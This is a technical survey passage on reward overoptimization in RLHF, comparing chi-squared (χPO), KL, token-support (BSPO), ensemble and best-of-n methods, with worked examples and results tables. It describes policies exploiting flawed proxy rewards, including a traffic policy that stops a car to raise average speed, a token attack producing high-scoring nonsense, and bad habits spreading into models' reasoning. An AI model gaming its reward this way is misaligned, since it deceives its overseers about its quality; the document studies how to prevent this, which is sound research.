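### A wrong guess about an unseen response

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the penalties with four possible responses to one prompt. Two of the responses, one excellent and one worthless, each have a probability of 0.5% under the reference model, so there is a 13% chance that neither appears in 100 comparisons. In that case, the data can't show which is which. The last two columns give the optimal policies at $\beta = 0.1$ when the reward model ranks these two in the wrong order.

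| Response | Reference model | True reward | Learned reward | KL penalty | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 93% |
| Rare, excellent | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Rare, worthless | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 60% | 3% |
| Common, worthless | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 4% |
| Average true reward | 0.26 | | | 0.20 | 0.47 |

The KL-penalized policy ends up worse than the reference model. It also makes both responses in the data less likely, including the decent one that people preferred. Researchers have often seen DPO lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, and the example shows that this can happen when probability shifts to a response that nobody compared.

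Comparing the penalties at the same $\beta$ favors χPO because its penalty is stronger. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.22$ would put 83% on the decent response and earn an average true reward of 0.42. The lasting difference is how quickly $\beta$ can fall as data accumulate. In this example, the KL penalty needs a $\beta$ above $1/(2\log N)$, or the worthless rare response overtakes the decent one. That threshold is 0.109 for 100 comparisons and still 0.036 for a million, while χPO can lower $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$.

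Using a version with a second prompt, Huang and colleagues prove that the KL-penalized policy's loss can shrink no faster than $1/\log N$. The loss they prove is only about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a million comparisons, so the result doesn't establish a large practical gap. The result also holds when DPO has an extra term for imitating the data, because imitating the data gives no information about which unseen response is better.

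An ensemble can do better than χPO here, or no better than a single reward model. Suppose five reward models make independent predictions, and each rare response is scored as the excellent one by at least one of them. Every rare response's minimum score across the models is then 0, while the decent response still scores 0.5, so a KL-penalized policy at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the decent response 99% of the time. If all five models make the same wrong prediction, the minimum equals the single model's score, the variance is zero, and the policy gives the worthless response 60% of the time, as before.

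If five reward models each guess independently with a 50% chance of being wrong, all five are wrong together only 3% of the time. But if their shared pretraining makes each of them 90% likely to guess wrong, all five are wrong together 59% of the time. The χPO policy does not depend on how many reward models agree.

This also helps with the earlier example of five reward models that all keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Penalizing their disagreement took only 0.02 points off a 100-word summary. If the reference model wrote summaries that long once in 10,000 and rewards spanned 5 points, χPO at $\beta = 0.1$ would keep them below 0.51% of the output, however highly the reward models scored them.

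This protection lowers the reward when the reward model's guess is right. In that case, the KL-penalized policy gives the excellent response 60% of the time and earns 0.80, while the χPO policy earns 0.50. If the guess is equally likely to be right or wrong, the KL penalty earns about 0.50 on average and χPO 0.48. In this example, caution prevents the bad outcome but doesn't raise the average. It would raise the average only if highly rated unseen responses were worse than well-tested ones more often than not, which is plausible when a policy searches a huge number of responses for high scores.

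### Longer training and weaker penalties

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, starting from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They varied $\beta$ and the number of passes through the data (epochs) and had GPT-4o judge the final summaries against a baseline. They averaged the win rates over three random seeds.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
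| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, one epoch with $\beta = 0.05$, DPO and χPO performed equally well, within the error of about 2 points. With longer training or a weaker penalty, DPO got much worse, but χPO mostly maintained its performance. In a two-epoch run, DPO peaked after about half an epoch and then declined, while χPO improved steadily before levelling off.

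χPO was not immune to overoptimization, since four epochs at $\beta = 0.05$ cost it 8 points. Part of its lead also comes from simply having more regularization, because χPO contains the whole KL penalty of DPO at the same $\beta$ plus another term, and its policies did stay much closer to the reference model. A fairer comparison gives each method its best setting in the table, and there the difference is 0.7 points. For a developer who can tune $\beta$ and stop at the right moment, these runs show little benefit. For one who can't, they show a large one.

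### Proxies that correlate with the goal

The reward need not come from preference data for the chi-squared divergence to be useful. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from any proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as a reference model. Let $\rho$ be that correlation, and measure the gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy. Then for any policy that does nothing the base policy never does,

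$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sqrt{C(\pi) - 1}\right)$$

Here $C$ measures coverage by the base policy. The proof again uses Cauchy-Schwarz. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain has variance $1-\rho^2$ under the base policy, and the divergence limits how much a new policy can exploit that part. For example, if $\rho = 0.8$, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation at a coverage coefficient of 2 must raise the true reward by at least half a standard deviation.

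This theorem makes no assumption about why the proxy is wrong. Too few comparisons, a bias that every reward model shares and a badly chosen formula all affect the result in the same way, through $\rho$. Unlike an ensemble, the penalty therefore protects against systematic errors, provided they are modest on the base policy's behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties in five settings where optimizing the proxy alone leads to bad outcomes. In a traffic simulator, the proxy is the average speed of all cars and the goal is short journeys. The trained policy stops a car on the motorway slip road, which keeps traffic on the motorway flowing freely, but the cars behind the stopped car never arrive. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy gives the price of insulin more weight than the patient's health.

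In tasks with many steps, small changes in behaviour can add up. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time may look close to the base policy while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also penalized differences from the base policy in how often each combination of situation and action occurs, using a second network to estimate those differences. For a single answer to a prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds at the best penalty strength. Every row but the last uses the penalty on combinations of situation and action. Higher is better, and units differ between rows.

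| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes (toy grid) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The chi-squared penalty beat the KL penalty in every row, usually by a small margin. Its lead was less consistent when penalties on actions alone and on situations alone were included, with chi-squared winning 8 of 13 matched comparisons and KL winning 5, including the best result on the pandemic task. What the penalty compared often mattered more than which divergence it used. On the insulin task, the chi-squared and KL penalties on actions alone both left the policy slightly worse than where it started.

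The language model experiment reused the 1.4-billion-parameter starting policy of Coste and colleagues. A 70-million-parameter reward model supplied the proxy reward, and an 8-billion-parameter one supplied the gold reward. The main difference in this experiment was how carefully one had to choose the penalty's strength.

| Penalty strength | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 8.80 | 9.20 |
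| 0.00025 | 9.48 | 14.05 |
| 0.0008 | 8.84 | 16.94 |
| 0.0025 | 14.22 | 16.84 |
| 0.008 | 12.73 | 16.71 |
| 0.025 | 16.81 | 16.59 |
| 0.08 | 16.52 | 16.43 |
| 0.25 | 16.33 | 16.22 |

The starting policy scored 16.37. The chi-squared penalty improved on that score over a hundredfold range of strengths, while the KL penalty did so only at two neighbouring settings. Below a strength of 0.0008, the chi-squared penalty also failed to improve on it. Equal strengths don't mean equal penalties, so the useful comparison is between the widths of the ranges rather than between individual rows.

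GPT-4o mini then compared answers from the best-tuned policies with those of the starting policy. Across five seeds, the chi-squared policies won between 52.0% and 54.0% of the time. Four of the KL policies did about as well, with a best result of 53.8%, but the fifth collapsed and won only 11.9%. That collapse matters to a developer who trains only one policy, even though the medians differ by just over a percentage point. Both penalties made training safer but limited the policies to a very small improvement.

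### When the penalty is too cautious

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound can be far below what a policy achieves. If the two rewards are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, best-of-4 sampling raises the true reward by 0.72 standard deviations, of which the bound guarantees 0.31. Best-of-64 sampling raises it by about 1.6 standard deviations, but the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

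Sometimes the penalty rules out any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation $\rho$ between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which some policy improves both the true and proxy rewards using only familiar actions, yet no policy has a positive guaranteed gain. When $\rho = 0.5$, their construction amounts to a problem in which two thirds of prompts have a good answer with a true reward of 1 and a bad answer with a true reward of −1. The base policy gives each answer half the time, and the proxy scores the good answer 1 and the bad answer 0. On the remaining prompts, the true reward is always 0 and the proxy reward is always −1.

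Always giving the good answer raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations, and maximizing the proxy without a penalty would find that policy. But the proxy gain is only 0.41, which is less than the penalty of 0.71. Both shrink in proportion for a smaller change in the same direction, so the best choice under the theorem's penalty is to leave the policy unchanged. The proxy's errors on the remaining prompts lower $\rho$ and so strengthen the penalty, although no policy can exploit them.

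Measuring distance to the wrong model causes more serious trouble. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tested χPO on a problem with three actions, one with an average reward of 1.5 and two with 1.0. When the reference model and the data both chose the best action 93% of the time, χPO did better than DPO. The researchers then kept the same data but used a reference model that chose the best action 0.025% of the time. χPO failed because it treated the action with the most data as the most uncertain.

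With $\beta = 0.001$ and a reward difference of 0.5, the growth limit allows the best action to become at most 501 times as likely. Even if χPO had learned the rewards perfectly, it would choose that action only about 12% of the time. More comparisons can't raise that percentage, because the penalty imposes the limit.

Barla and colleagues also ran an independent test on larger language models. They used the UltraFeedback dataset, whose responses came from many models, so the theorem's condition on the source of the data did not hold. They compared each method's best checkpoint with the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, a language-model benchmark.

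| Initial model | χPO | DPO with imitation term | Ensemble of DPO policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 70.7% | 69.7% | 76.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 82.8% | 72.4% | 87.2% |

The ensemble is the researchers' own method, so they had a reason to tune it harder than the other methods. Even without its guarantee, χPO improved both initial models substantially, and on Mistral it beat DPO with an imitation term by 10 points. Because the test used each method's best checkpoint, it doesn't measure how well χPO performs when training goes on too long, which is where it had its clearest advantage on the Reddit summaries.

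## Keeping generation to tokens the data supports

The chi-squared penalty limits how much more likely any response can become, so it holds back good responses as much as bad ones. Restricting the policy to the support of the data would rule out only responses unlike those that people compared. But nearly every long response has a tiny probability under any model, so a threshold on whole responses would exclude almost everything. Single tokens have much larger probabilities, so *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the restriction one token at a time. Its method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), gives the lowest possible value to any token that the preference data make implausible at that point in the text.

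### A reward model that also predicts the data

A reward model usually has an output layer that produces a score in place of the one that predicts the next token. Dai and colleagues keep both layers and train them together by minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \pi_{\text{data}}(a_t \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\Big]$$

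The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second, weighted by $\alpha = 0.01$, trains the network to predict each token $a_t$ of the responses in the dataset from the prompt and the tokens before it. The same network gives both a score and an estimate of how well a token fits the data the score was learned from. Adding the second term hardly changed the accuracy on held-out comparisons at any of three model sizes.

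In the theory, a token is supported if its probability under $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is above zero. A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice Dai and colleagues use a threshold of $10^{-4}$. At most 10,000 tokens can exceed it at any step, and usually far fewer do. They also tried thresholds from $10^{-3}$ down to $10^{-7}$. Results were similar between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$, but the gold reward improved more slowly at both extremes. They attribute this to the highest threshold rejecting acceptable tokens and the lowest letting unfamiliar ones through.

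### The modified Bellman update

As before, the state $s$ is the text so far and the action $a$ is the next token. $Q(s,a)$ is the learned reward to expect if the policy writes $a$ and then continues as it normally would. BSPO changes the Bellman update for unsupported tokens only:

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s) > 0 \\[4pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

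where $Q_{\min}$ is at or below every value that a token could really have. The reward $r(s,a)$ is zero until the last token, which receives the reward model's score for the whole response.

Suppose each response has two tokens, with $\gamma = 1$ and $Q_{\min} = -15$. The reward model badly overrates one of the three possible responses.

| First token | Second token | Second token supported | Learned reward |
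|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | Yes | 4 |
| A | D | No | 9 (a mistake) |
| B | E | Yes | 3 |

Suppose the current policy follows A with C half the time and with D the other half. Under ordinary training, A is worth 6.5 and the policy moves towards the overrated response AD. With the modified update, D is worth −15, so A is worth $(4 - 15)/2 = -5.5$ and B looks better. A is a supported token, but its value has fallen because the policy often follows it with an unsupported one. Once the policy learns to write C after A, A's value rises to 4 and A becomes the best first token.

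Supported tokens therefore keep their ordinary values only under a policy that already avoids unsupported ones. Dai and colleagues prove this, and also prove that repeatedly re-estimating the values and switching the policy to the highest-valued token improves the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

"Best" here means best according to the learned reward. The theorem does not involve the true reward or limit how bad the final policy could be, unlike the guarantee for χPO. It also requires exact values, a perfect model of the data and a policy that can represent any choice of tokens. The convergence proof also assumes that each new policy has some chance of reaching every possible text, but a policy that always writes the highest-valued token produces only one response per prompt. In the example, a policy that had switched entirely to B would never write A again,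 so training would not update A's value to 4. The conclusion still holds if the algorithm updates every state, including those the policy no longer visits. That is feasible for three responses but not for language, and in practice training relies on the policy continuing to sample other tokens.

### How large the penalty is in practice

BSPO builds on PPO, which trains a second network to estimate the value of the text so far. After an unsupported token, BSPO sets the target for that estimate to −15. Results were similar for targets between −10 and −25 in a setting where the lowest reward was −10.

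PPO does not pass this whole drop on to the token that caused it. It judges a token by the change in estimated value that follows, plus all later changes with steadily shrinking weights. Suppose the estimate is 5 before an unsupported token, −15 just after it, and 5 again after the next token. It recovers because the published algorithm checks only the latest token. If each later change counts for 95% of the one before, a common setting, the unsupported token is charged

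$$-20 + 0.95 \times 20 = -1$$

instead of −20. An unsupported token that raises the learned reward by more than about one point could then still pay off. The restriction works in practice as a moderate penalty, triggered by low probability under the data instead of by disagreement among reward models. This may also be why the choice of target matters so little, since moving it from −10 to −25 changes the charge only from 0.75 to 1.5.

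### Testing the premise

BSPO can help only if the reward model is less reliable on responses that contain unsupported tokens. To test this, Dai and colleagues collected responses produced during ordinary PPO training and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. They then measured how often the proxy reward model and the gold model preferred the same response in a pair. In the main run, the two models agreed on 75.91% of the pairs with supported responses, about the same as on the proxy's test set, and on 58.10% of the pairs with unsupported ones. In two further runs with different random seeds, agreement was 71.56% against 62.25%, and 74.81% against 59.01%.

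Unsupported tokens may not be the cause of the gap, even though it is large and appeared in all three runs. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so a larger share of them came from policies that had already learned to exploit the proxy. They are probably also longer, because a single unsupported token puts a response in that group. If each token had a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, 37% of 200-token responses would contain none, but only 8% of 500-token responses. Comparing responses of similar length from the same stage of training would show how much the tokens themselves matter.

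Discouraging unsupported tokens may still help if they reliably accompany bad scores, even without causing them. The more serious problem is that the proxy also got about a quarter of the supported pairs wrong, and BSPO does nothing about those.

### Against ensembles and KL penalties

For the main comparison, Dai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter gold model on 57,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and had it relabel 30,000 examples. They trained proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those labels and used them to optimize Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter policy. They compared their method with PPO with and without a KL penalty, constrained PPO, and ensembles of four reward models using either the minimum rule or the variance penalty.

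Constrained PPO tries to stop the proxy reward at the level where the gold reward starts to fall. Dai and colleagues found that level by running ordinary PPO several times, scoring the results with the gold model and choosing the most cautious threshold. A developer without a gold model could not find the threshold this way. Even with this threshold, the gold reward kept changing while the proxy reward stayed near it.

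The proxy reward rose under every method. The gold reward eventually fell with most of the alternatives, but under BSPO it kept rising for all three proxies and ended highest. BSPO also had the highest win rate against the initial model with the largest proxy. The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply in the runs that overoptimized and stayed low under BSPO, so the penalty did discourage them, even though it reached the policy in weakened form.

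BSPO's gold reward also held up at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already deteriorated. This would make sense if the data cover good responses that the initial model seldom writes. UltraFeedback contains responses from many models, some of them much stronger than Alpaca, so a policy could move far from Alpaca and still write responses like those in the data.

The comparison with ensembles is less convincing, because the published algorithm for BSPO includes a KL penalty and the description of the ensembles does not. Coste and colleagues had found that, under PPO, cautious ensembles without a small KL penalty only slowed the decline. If the ensembles here ran without one, they were at a known disadvantage. The tables of settings for BSPO and the reward models don't list the strength of the variance penalty. The four ensemble members also differed only in their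 random seeds, so they were likely to share errors.

Response lengths give some idea of what each method allowed. Responses from ordinary PPO and the variance-penalized ensemble drifted towards the maximum length. The minimum rule and the KL penalty produced shorter responses, and BSPO's fell in between, although BSPO does not explicitly take length into account.

Dai and colleagues repeated parts of the comparison under harder conditions. With 15% of the labels wrong, every method reached a lower gold reward, but BSPO still did best. On the smaller AlpacaFarm dataset, the proxy was less accurate and both PPO and the minimum rule overoptimized earlier, while BSPO kept improving. BSPO also won about 74% of comparisons with a DPO policy and 70% with a policy trained by a version of DPO that adds an imitation term.

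### A test with GPT-4o as judge

In all of these experiments, a reward model stood in for human judgement. For a more realistic test, Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on UltraFeedback's preferences, where it reached 82.94% accuracy. They then had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies. They compared their method only with PPO and the minimum rule. The table gives win rates against the initial model at two points in training.

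| Method | 79 steps | 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, minimum rule | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

At step 158, BSPO beat the ensemble in 56.8% of direct comparisons. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 250 prompts, which would make the standard error about 3 points. If so, BSPO's lead over the initial model is clear, and its lead over the ensemble is about two standard errors. PPO's 4-point drop, which Dai and colleagues call severe, could be due to chance.

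The test is also not fully independent, because UltraFeedback's preferences came from GPT-4, a model closely related to the judge, and the two are likely to share biases that people don't have. The ensemble's performance barely dropped between the two checkpoints, so the methods differ mainly in how much they gained, not in whether they avoided a collapse.

### An independent implementation

Ono and colleagues found no public code for BSPO, so they wrote their own version for the comparison in which their three-member ensembles did poorly. They chose BSPO's threshold from $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$ based on the gold win rate. The last three columns show BSPO's win rate minus each alternative's, in percentage points.

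| Task and policy | BSPO win rate | vs starting model | vs ordinary training | vs ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 40.4% | +24.7 | +19.4 | +34.3 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78.3% | +51.0 | +11.4 | +18.7 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 50.0% | +24.8 | −13.6 | +11.9 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 63.1% | +27.5 | −26.8 | −18.7 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.3% | −6.5 | +4.4 | −7.0 |
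| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 43.8% | −4.1 | +1.5 | −3.1 |

BSPO beat the ensemble in three of the six settings. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on summaries, it did better than every other method, including the one Ono and colleagues proposed. Across the three seeds averaged in each of the first two rows, its win rates had standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points, compared with 5.4 and 3.1 for ordinary training. When a different language model judged the Pythia 1B summaries, BSPO won 21.9% of the time, ordinary training 13.3% and the ensemble 3.5%, so the order did not depend on the gold model.

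The other rows are much less favourable to BSPO, though each of its figures there comes from a single run. On instructions, BSPO left both policies worse than they started. With the 3-billion-parameter model on summaries, ordinary training with a small KL penalty reached 89.9%, nearly 27 points more than BSPO.

The source of the preference data may explain why these results differ from the original ones. Ono and colleagues sampled both responses in every pair from the starting model, so the supported tokens were ones that model would plausibly write anyway. Dai and colleagues used data from many models, which gave a weak policy better text to move towards. If so, a token restriction is most useful when the data contain better answers than the policy's own. Neither group tested this directly, and their experiments also differed in models, tasks, response lengths and training algorithms.

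BSPO took 25% to 32% longer per training step than the ordinary method in these runs, although Dai and colleagues describe its overhead over PPO as negligible. Part of the gap may come from the value network, which PPO already needs but the GRPO variant that Ono and colleagues used as their baseline does not.

### Unfamiliar answers made of familiar tokens

A token threshold reliably catches only responses that contain a very unlikely token. In the earlier example, the reference model writes a bad response once in a million times. Suppose the data model gives that response the same probability. If it is rare because one token has a probability of one in a million, BSPO penalizes that token. But a sequence of ten tokens with a probability of 25% each is about as rare, since $0.25^{10} \approx 0.00000095$. Each token is far above the threshold, so a policy could produce the sequence every time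 without penalty. χPO would limit both responses equally.

The rule tests only whether each token fits the text so far, so it can miss repetition that makes the text itself unusual. Once a text has repeated a sentence twice, a language model usually gives a high probability to a third repetition. Each token then looks well supported even if no response in the data repeats itself in that way. A long response can pass for the same reason, as long as each sentence is a plausible continuation of the last.

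Restricting generation to supported tokens should work better against outright nonsense. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes an attack called TOMPA that manipulates tokens directly instead of changing the meaning of a response. It can produce nonsense that the reward model still scores highly, and such strings are likely to contain many improbable tokens. The paper instead uses a penalty based on the Rényi divergence, which at order 2 is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient and so applies to whole responses. With this penalty at orders 2 and 4, the gold reward levelled off instead of declining.

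Another way to judge whole responses is to measure their distance from familiar ones inside the reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) takes the embedding $h$ of a response and compares it with the average embedding $v$ of responses from the fine-tuned starting model, whose covariance is $\Sigma$. If the reward model's final weights are off by $\Delta$, the resulting error in the response's reward relative to that average satisfies

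$$\big|\Delta^\top (h - v)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma\, \Delta}\;\sqrt{(h-v)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-v)}$$

The second square root is the number of standard deviations between the response and the familiar ones, and the method penalizes responses for this distance. This restriction on the policy is therefore also an uncertainty penalty, much like the last-layer penalty of Zhang and colleagues. It can flag an unusual combination of ordinary tokens if the embedding reflects that the combination is unusual. A different weakness is that it measures familiarity by the starting model's responses, which may not be the ones that people compared.

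*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses no model of the data. It derives a link between a reward model's accuracy and how flat the objective is around the trained policy, meaning how little the objective changes when the policy's parameters change slightly. Training then penalizes large gradients to steer the policy towards flat regions. In the experiments, gradient size and reward accuracy were correlated, and the penalty raised the win rate in RLHF as judged by a GPT model. The comparisons may not cover a flat region, so the penalty is an indirect substitute for a support constraint.

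### New prompts and errors within the support

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for a prompt unlike those in the preference data, there may be no response on which the reward model is reliable. The token rule is unlikely to detect such prompts. If the comparisons contain no programming questions, for example, the data model will probably still give sensible code a high probability, because it started as a general language model trained on a great deal of code, and training on the preference data adjusts it only lightly. The code tokens then count as supported although nobody compared any programs. The threshold here measures something closer to ordinary plausibility than to coverage by comparisons.

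On familiar prompts, the restriction doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes about familiar text. For example, the lists that spread in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues already made up about one response in twelve in the preference data, so a bullet point's probability is far above any threshold BSPO would use. In theory, the restriction even encourages this kind of exploitation, since the best policy it allows always gives the supported response with the highest learned reward. *LASER* (2026), a support-constrained method for control tasks, uses a constraint to prevent unfamiliar actions and a separate bonus for randomness to keep the policy from collapsing onto a few familiar ones.

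In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing against preference reward models. Undesirable patterns that the reward models scored highly spread to most responses, and even to the trained models' written reasoning, which the reward models did not explicitly score. To counter this, a language model reads samples from the training run at intervals and writes a penalty for each bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A second model applies the penalties to every response. With these penalties, training could continue for longer and produced better results on external benchmarks. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. Unlike a support rule, this approach can correct the reward model's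 mistakes about familiar text, but only those that the language model detects.

Preference data also supports bad answers, because every comparison includes a rejected response. In safety data, the rejected response may contain dangerous instructions, and the data then supports its tokens as strongly as those of the preferred refusal. Only the reward keeps the policy away from the dangerous tokens. *LASER* similarly warns that support constraints alone do not guarantee safe behaviour in robots, because a dataset may contain unsafe actions and the learned model of the data can be wrong.

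*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a wrong proxy reward without correcting it. The paper argues for correcting the reward first and then optimizing it within whatever region is allowed. The same reasoning applies when the allowed region consists of tokens the data supports.

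### Good answers that the data lack

A support constraint is less restrictive than imitating the data. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) notes that the policy may ignore how often each supported action occurred. BSPO's constraint treats a token with 1% probability under the data model the same as one with 90%, whereas a KL penalty measured from the data would be far larger for always writing the rarer token.

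This freedom matters when the data are mediocre. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), which trains models to answer online reviews, argues that forcing a policy to match the distribution of poor data is too conservative and leads to a poor policy. BSPO can instead combine the best parts of different responses, as long as each token is plausible where it appears.

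BSPO cannot easily go beyond what the data supports. If the correct answer to a medical question depends on a technical term to which the data model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000, BSPO penalizes the term as it would nonsense. An uncertainty penalty might not penalize it if several reward models all gave the answer a high score. A high reward can outweigh BSPO's penalty only because the implementation weakens the penalty. Under the exact update, no reward would be high enough. A lower threshold would allow the term, along with every other token of similar probability. The more reliable remedy is to include responses from stronger models or experts in the comparisons, which widens the support and also trains the reward model on better answers.

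## Best-of-n selection as the number of samples grows

Best-of-n sampling never leaves the reference model's support, because every candidate is a sample from that model, but the gold reward can still fall once n is large enough. Developers can raise n without retraining, so best-of-n shows the effect of increasing optimization pressure without a learning rate or stopping point confounding the result. Penalizing uncertain rewards and restricting outputs to what the preference data supports both have versions that change only the final choice among the candidates.

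### How a rare mistake takes over

Best-of-n selection makes any response at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad, but the reward model scores these bad responses above all others. Best-of-n then returns a bad response whenever the samples include one.

| n | Chance of returning a bad response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 128 | 12% |
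| 1,024 | 64% |
| 8,192 | 99.97% |

A small n protects against the mistake only because the samples seldom include an output that the reward model misjudges. A test on ordinary samples would hardly reveal the problem, since the reward model judges 99.9% of them correctly.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how much such mistakes can cost. Three of them had also worked on χPO. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses, $R$ the range of the rewards, and $C^\dagger$ the coverage coefficient of a policy one would like to match, measured against the reference model. Once n is somewhat larger than $C^\dagger$, best-of-n falls short of that policy by at most about

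$$R\,\frac{C^\dagger\log(R/\epsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\epsilon^2}$$

The first term accounts for the risk that none of the n samples is as good as the other policy's responses, and it shrinks as n grows. The second accounts for the reward model's errors. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so its coverage coefficient is at most n, and the average error can grow by a factor of at most $\sqrt n$.

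The second term reflects a loss that can actually occur, not just a weakness of the proof. For every sufficiently large n, Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which best-of-n loses about $\sqrt{n\epsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors, even though the reference model covers a much better policy well. A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a share $1/n$ of the responses are worse than the rest by $\epsilon\sqrt n$, but the reward model scores them slightly higher. Its root-mean-square error is then about $\epsilon$. The samples include a bad response about 63% of the time, and best-of-n then selects it, so the average loss is about $0.63\,\epsilon\sqrt n$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the loss is about 0.06 at n = 100 and 0.63 at n = 10,000.

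The worst case here is different for each n. With one fixed reward model, the loss levels off once nearly every set of n samples contains the bad response. Measured losses also grow more slowly than the worst case. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted, the term that lowers the gold reward grows roughly with $\log n$, which doubles between n = 100 and n = 10,000, while $\sqrt n$ grows tenfold.

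Tuning n helps, but it doesn't make best-of-n optimal in the worst case. If we ignore constants and logarithms, then for $C^\dagger = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $R = 1$ the bound is lowest near n = 160, where it is 0.19. The best that any selection method could guarantee is about $\sqrt{C^\dagger}\,\epsilon$, or 0.03. As the reward model improves, the worst-case loss of well-tuned best-of-n shrinks only as $\epsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible guarantee shrinks as $\epsilon$.

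### When best-of-n is good enough

The gap closes if no response is much more likely under the better policy than under the reference model. The coverage coefficient is an average of the ratio between these two probabilities, so it can be small even when the largest ratio is huge. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to one in a thousand and otherwise closely matches the reference model. Its coverage coefficient is about 2, but its largest ratio is 1,000. Best-of-n achieves the ideal rate, up to a logarithm, if the largest ratio is used in place of the average.

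The average and largest ratios are equal for questions with right and wrong answers. If the reference model is right 5% of the time, the ideal policy makes every correct answer 20 times as likely, so both ratios are 20. A well-tuned best-of-n is then close to optimal. Most of the experiments use such questions, which affects how their results can be interpreted.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, extend the defence to open-ended tasks. They argue that average true reward means little when people only compare responses. They measure success by win rate, and the reward model's error by how often it misranks a pair of typical responses. By these measures, a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor for any kind of reward, though it still gets worse when n is too large.

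### Separating search from caution

In best-of-n, one number controls both how widely the method searches and how far it trusts the reward model. The alternative of Huang and colleagues uses n for the search and a separate penalty strength $\beta$ for the caution. It aims at the policy that maximizes the learned reward minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence from the reference model:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\Big\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \theta(x)}{\beta}\Big\}$$

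The threshold $\theta(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below it never appear, and the weight of those above it rises linearly with the score instead of exponentially.

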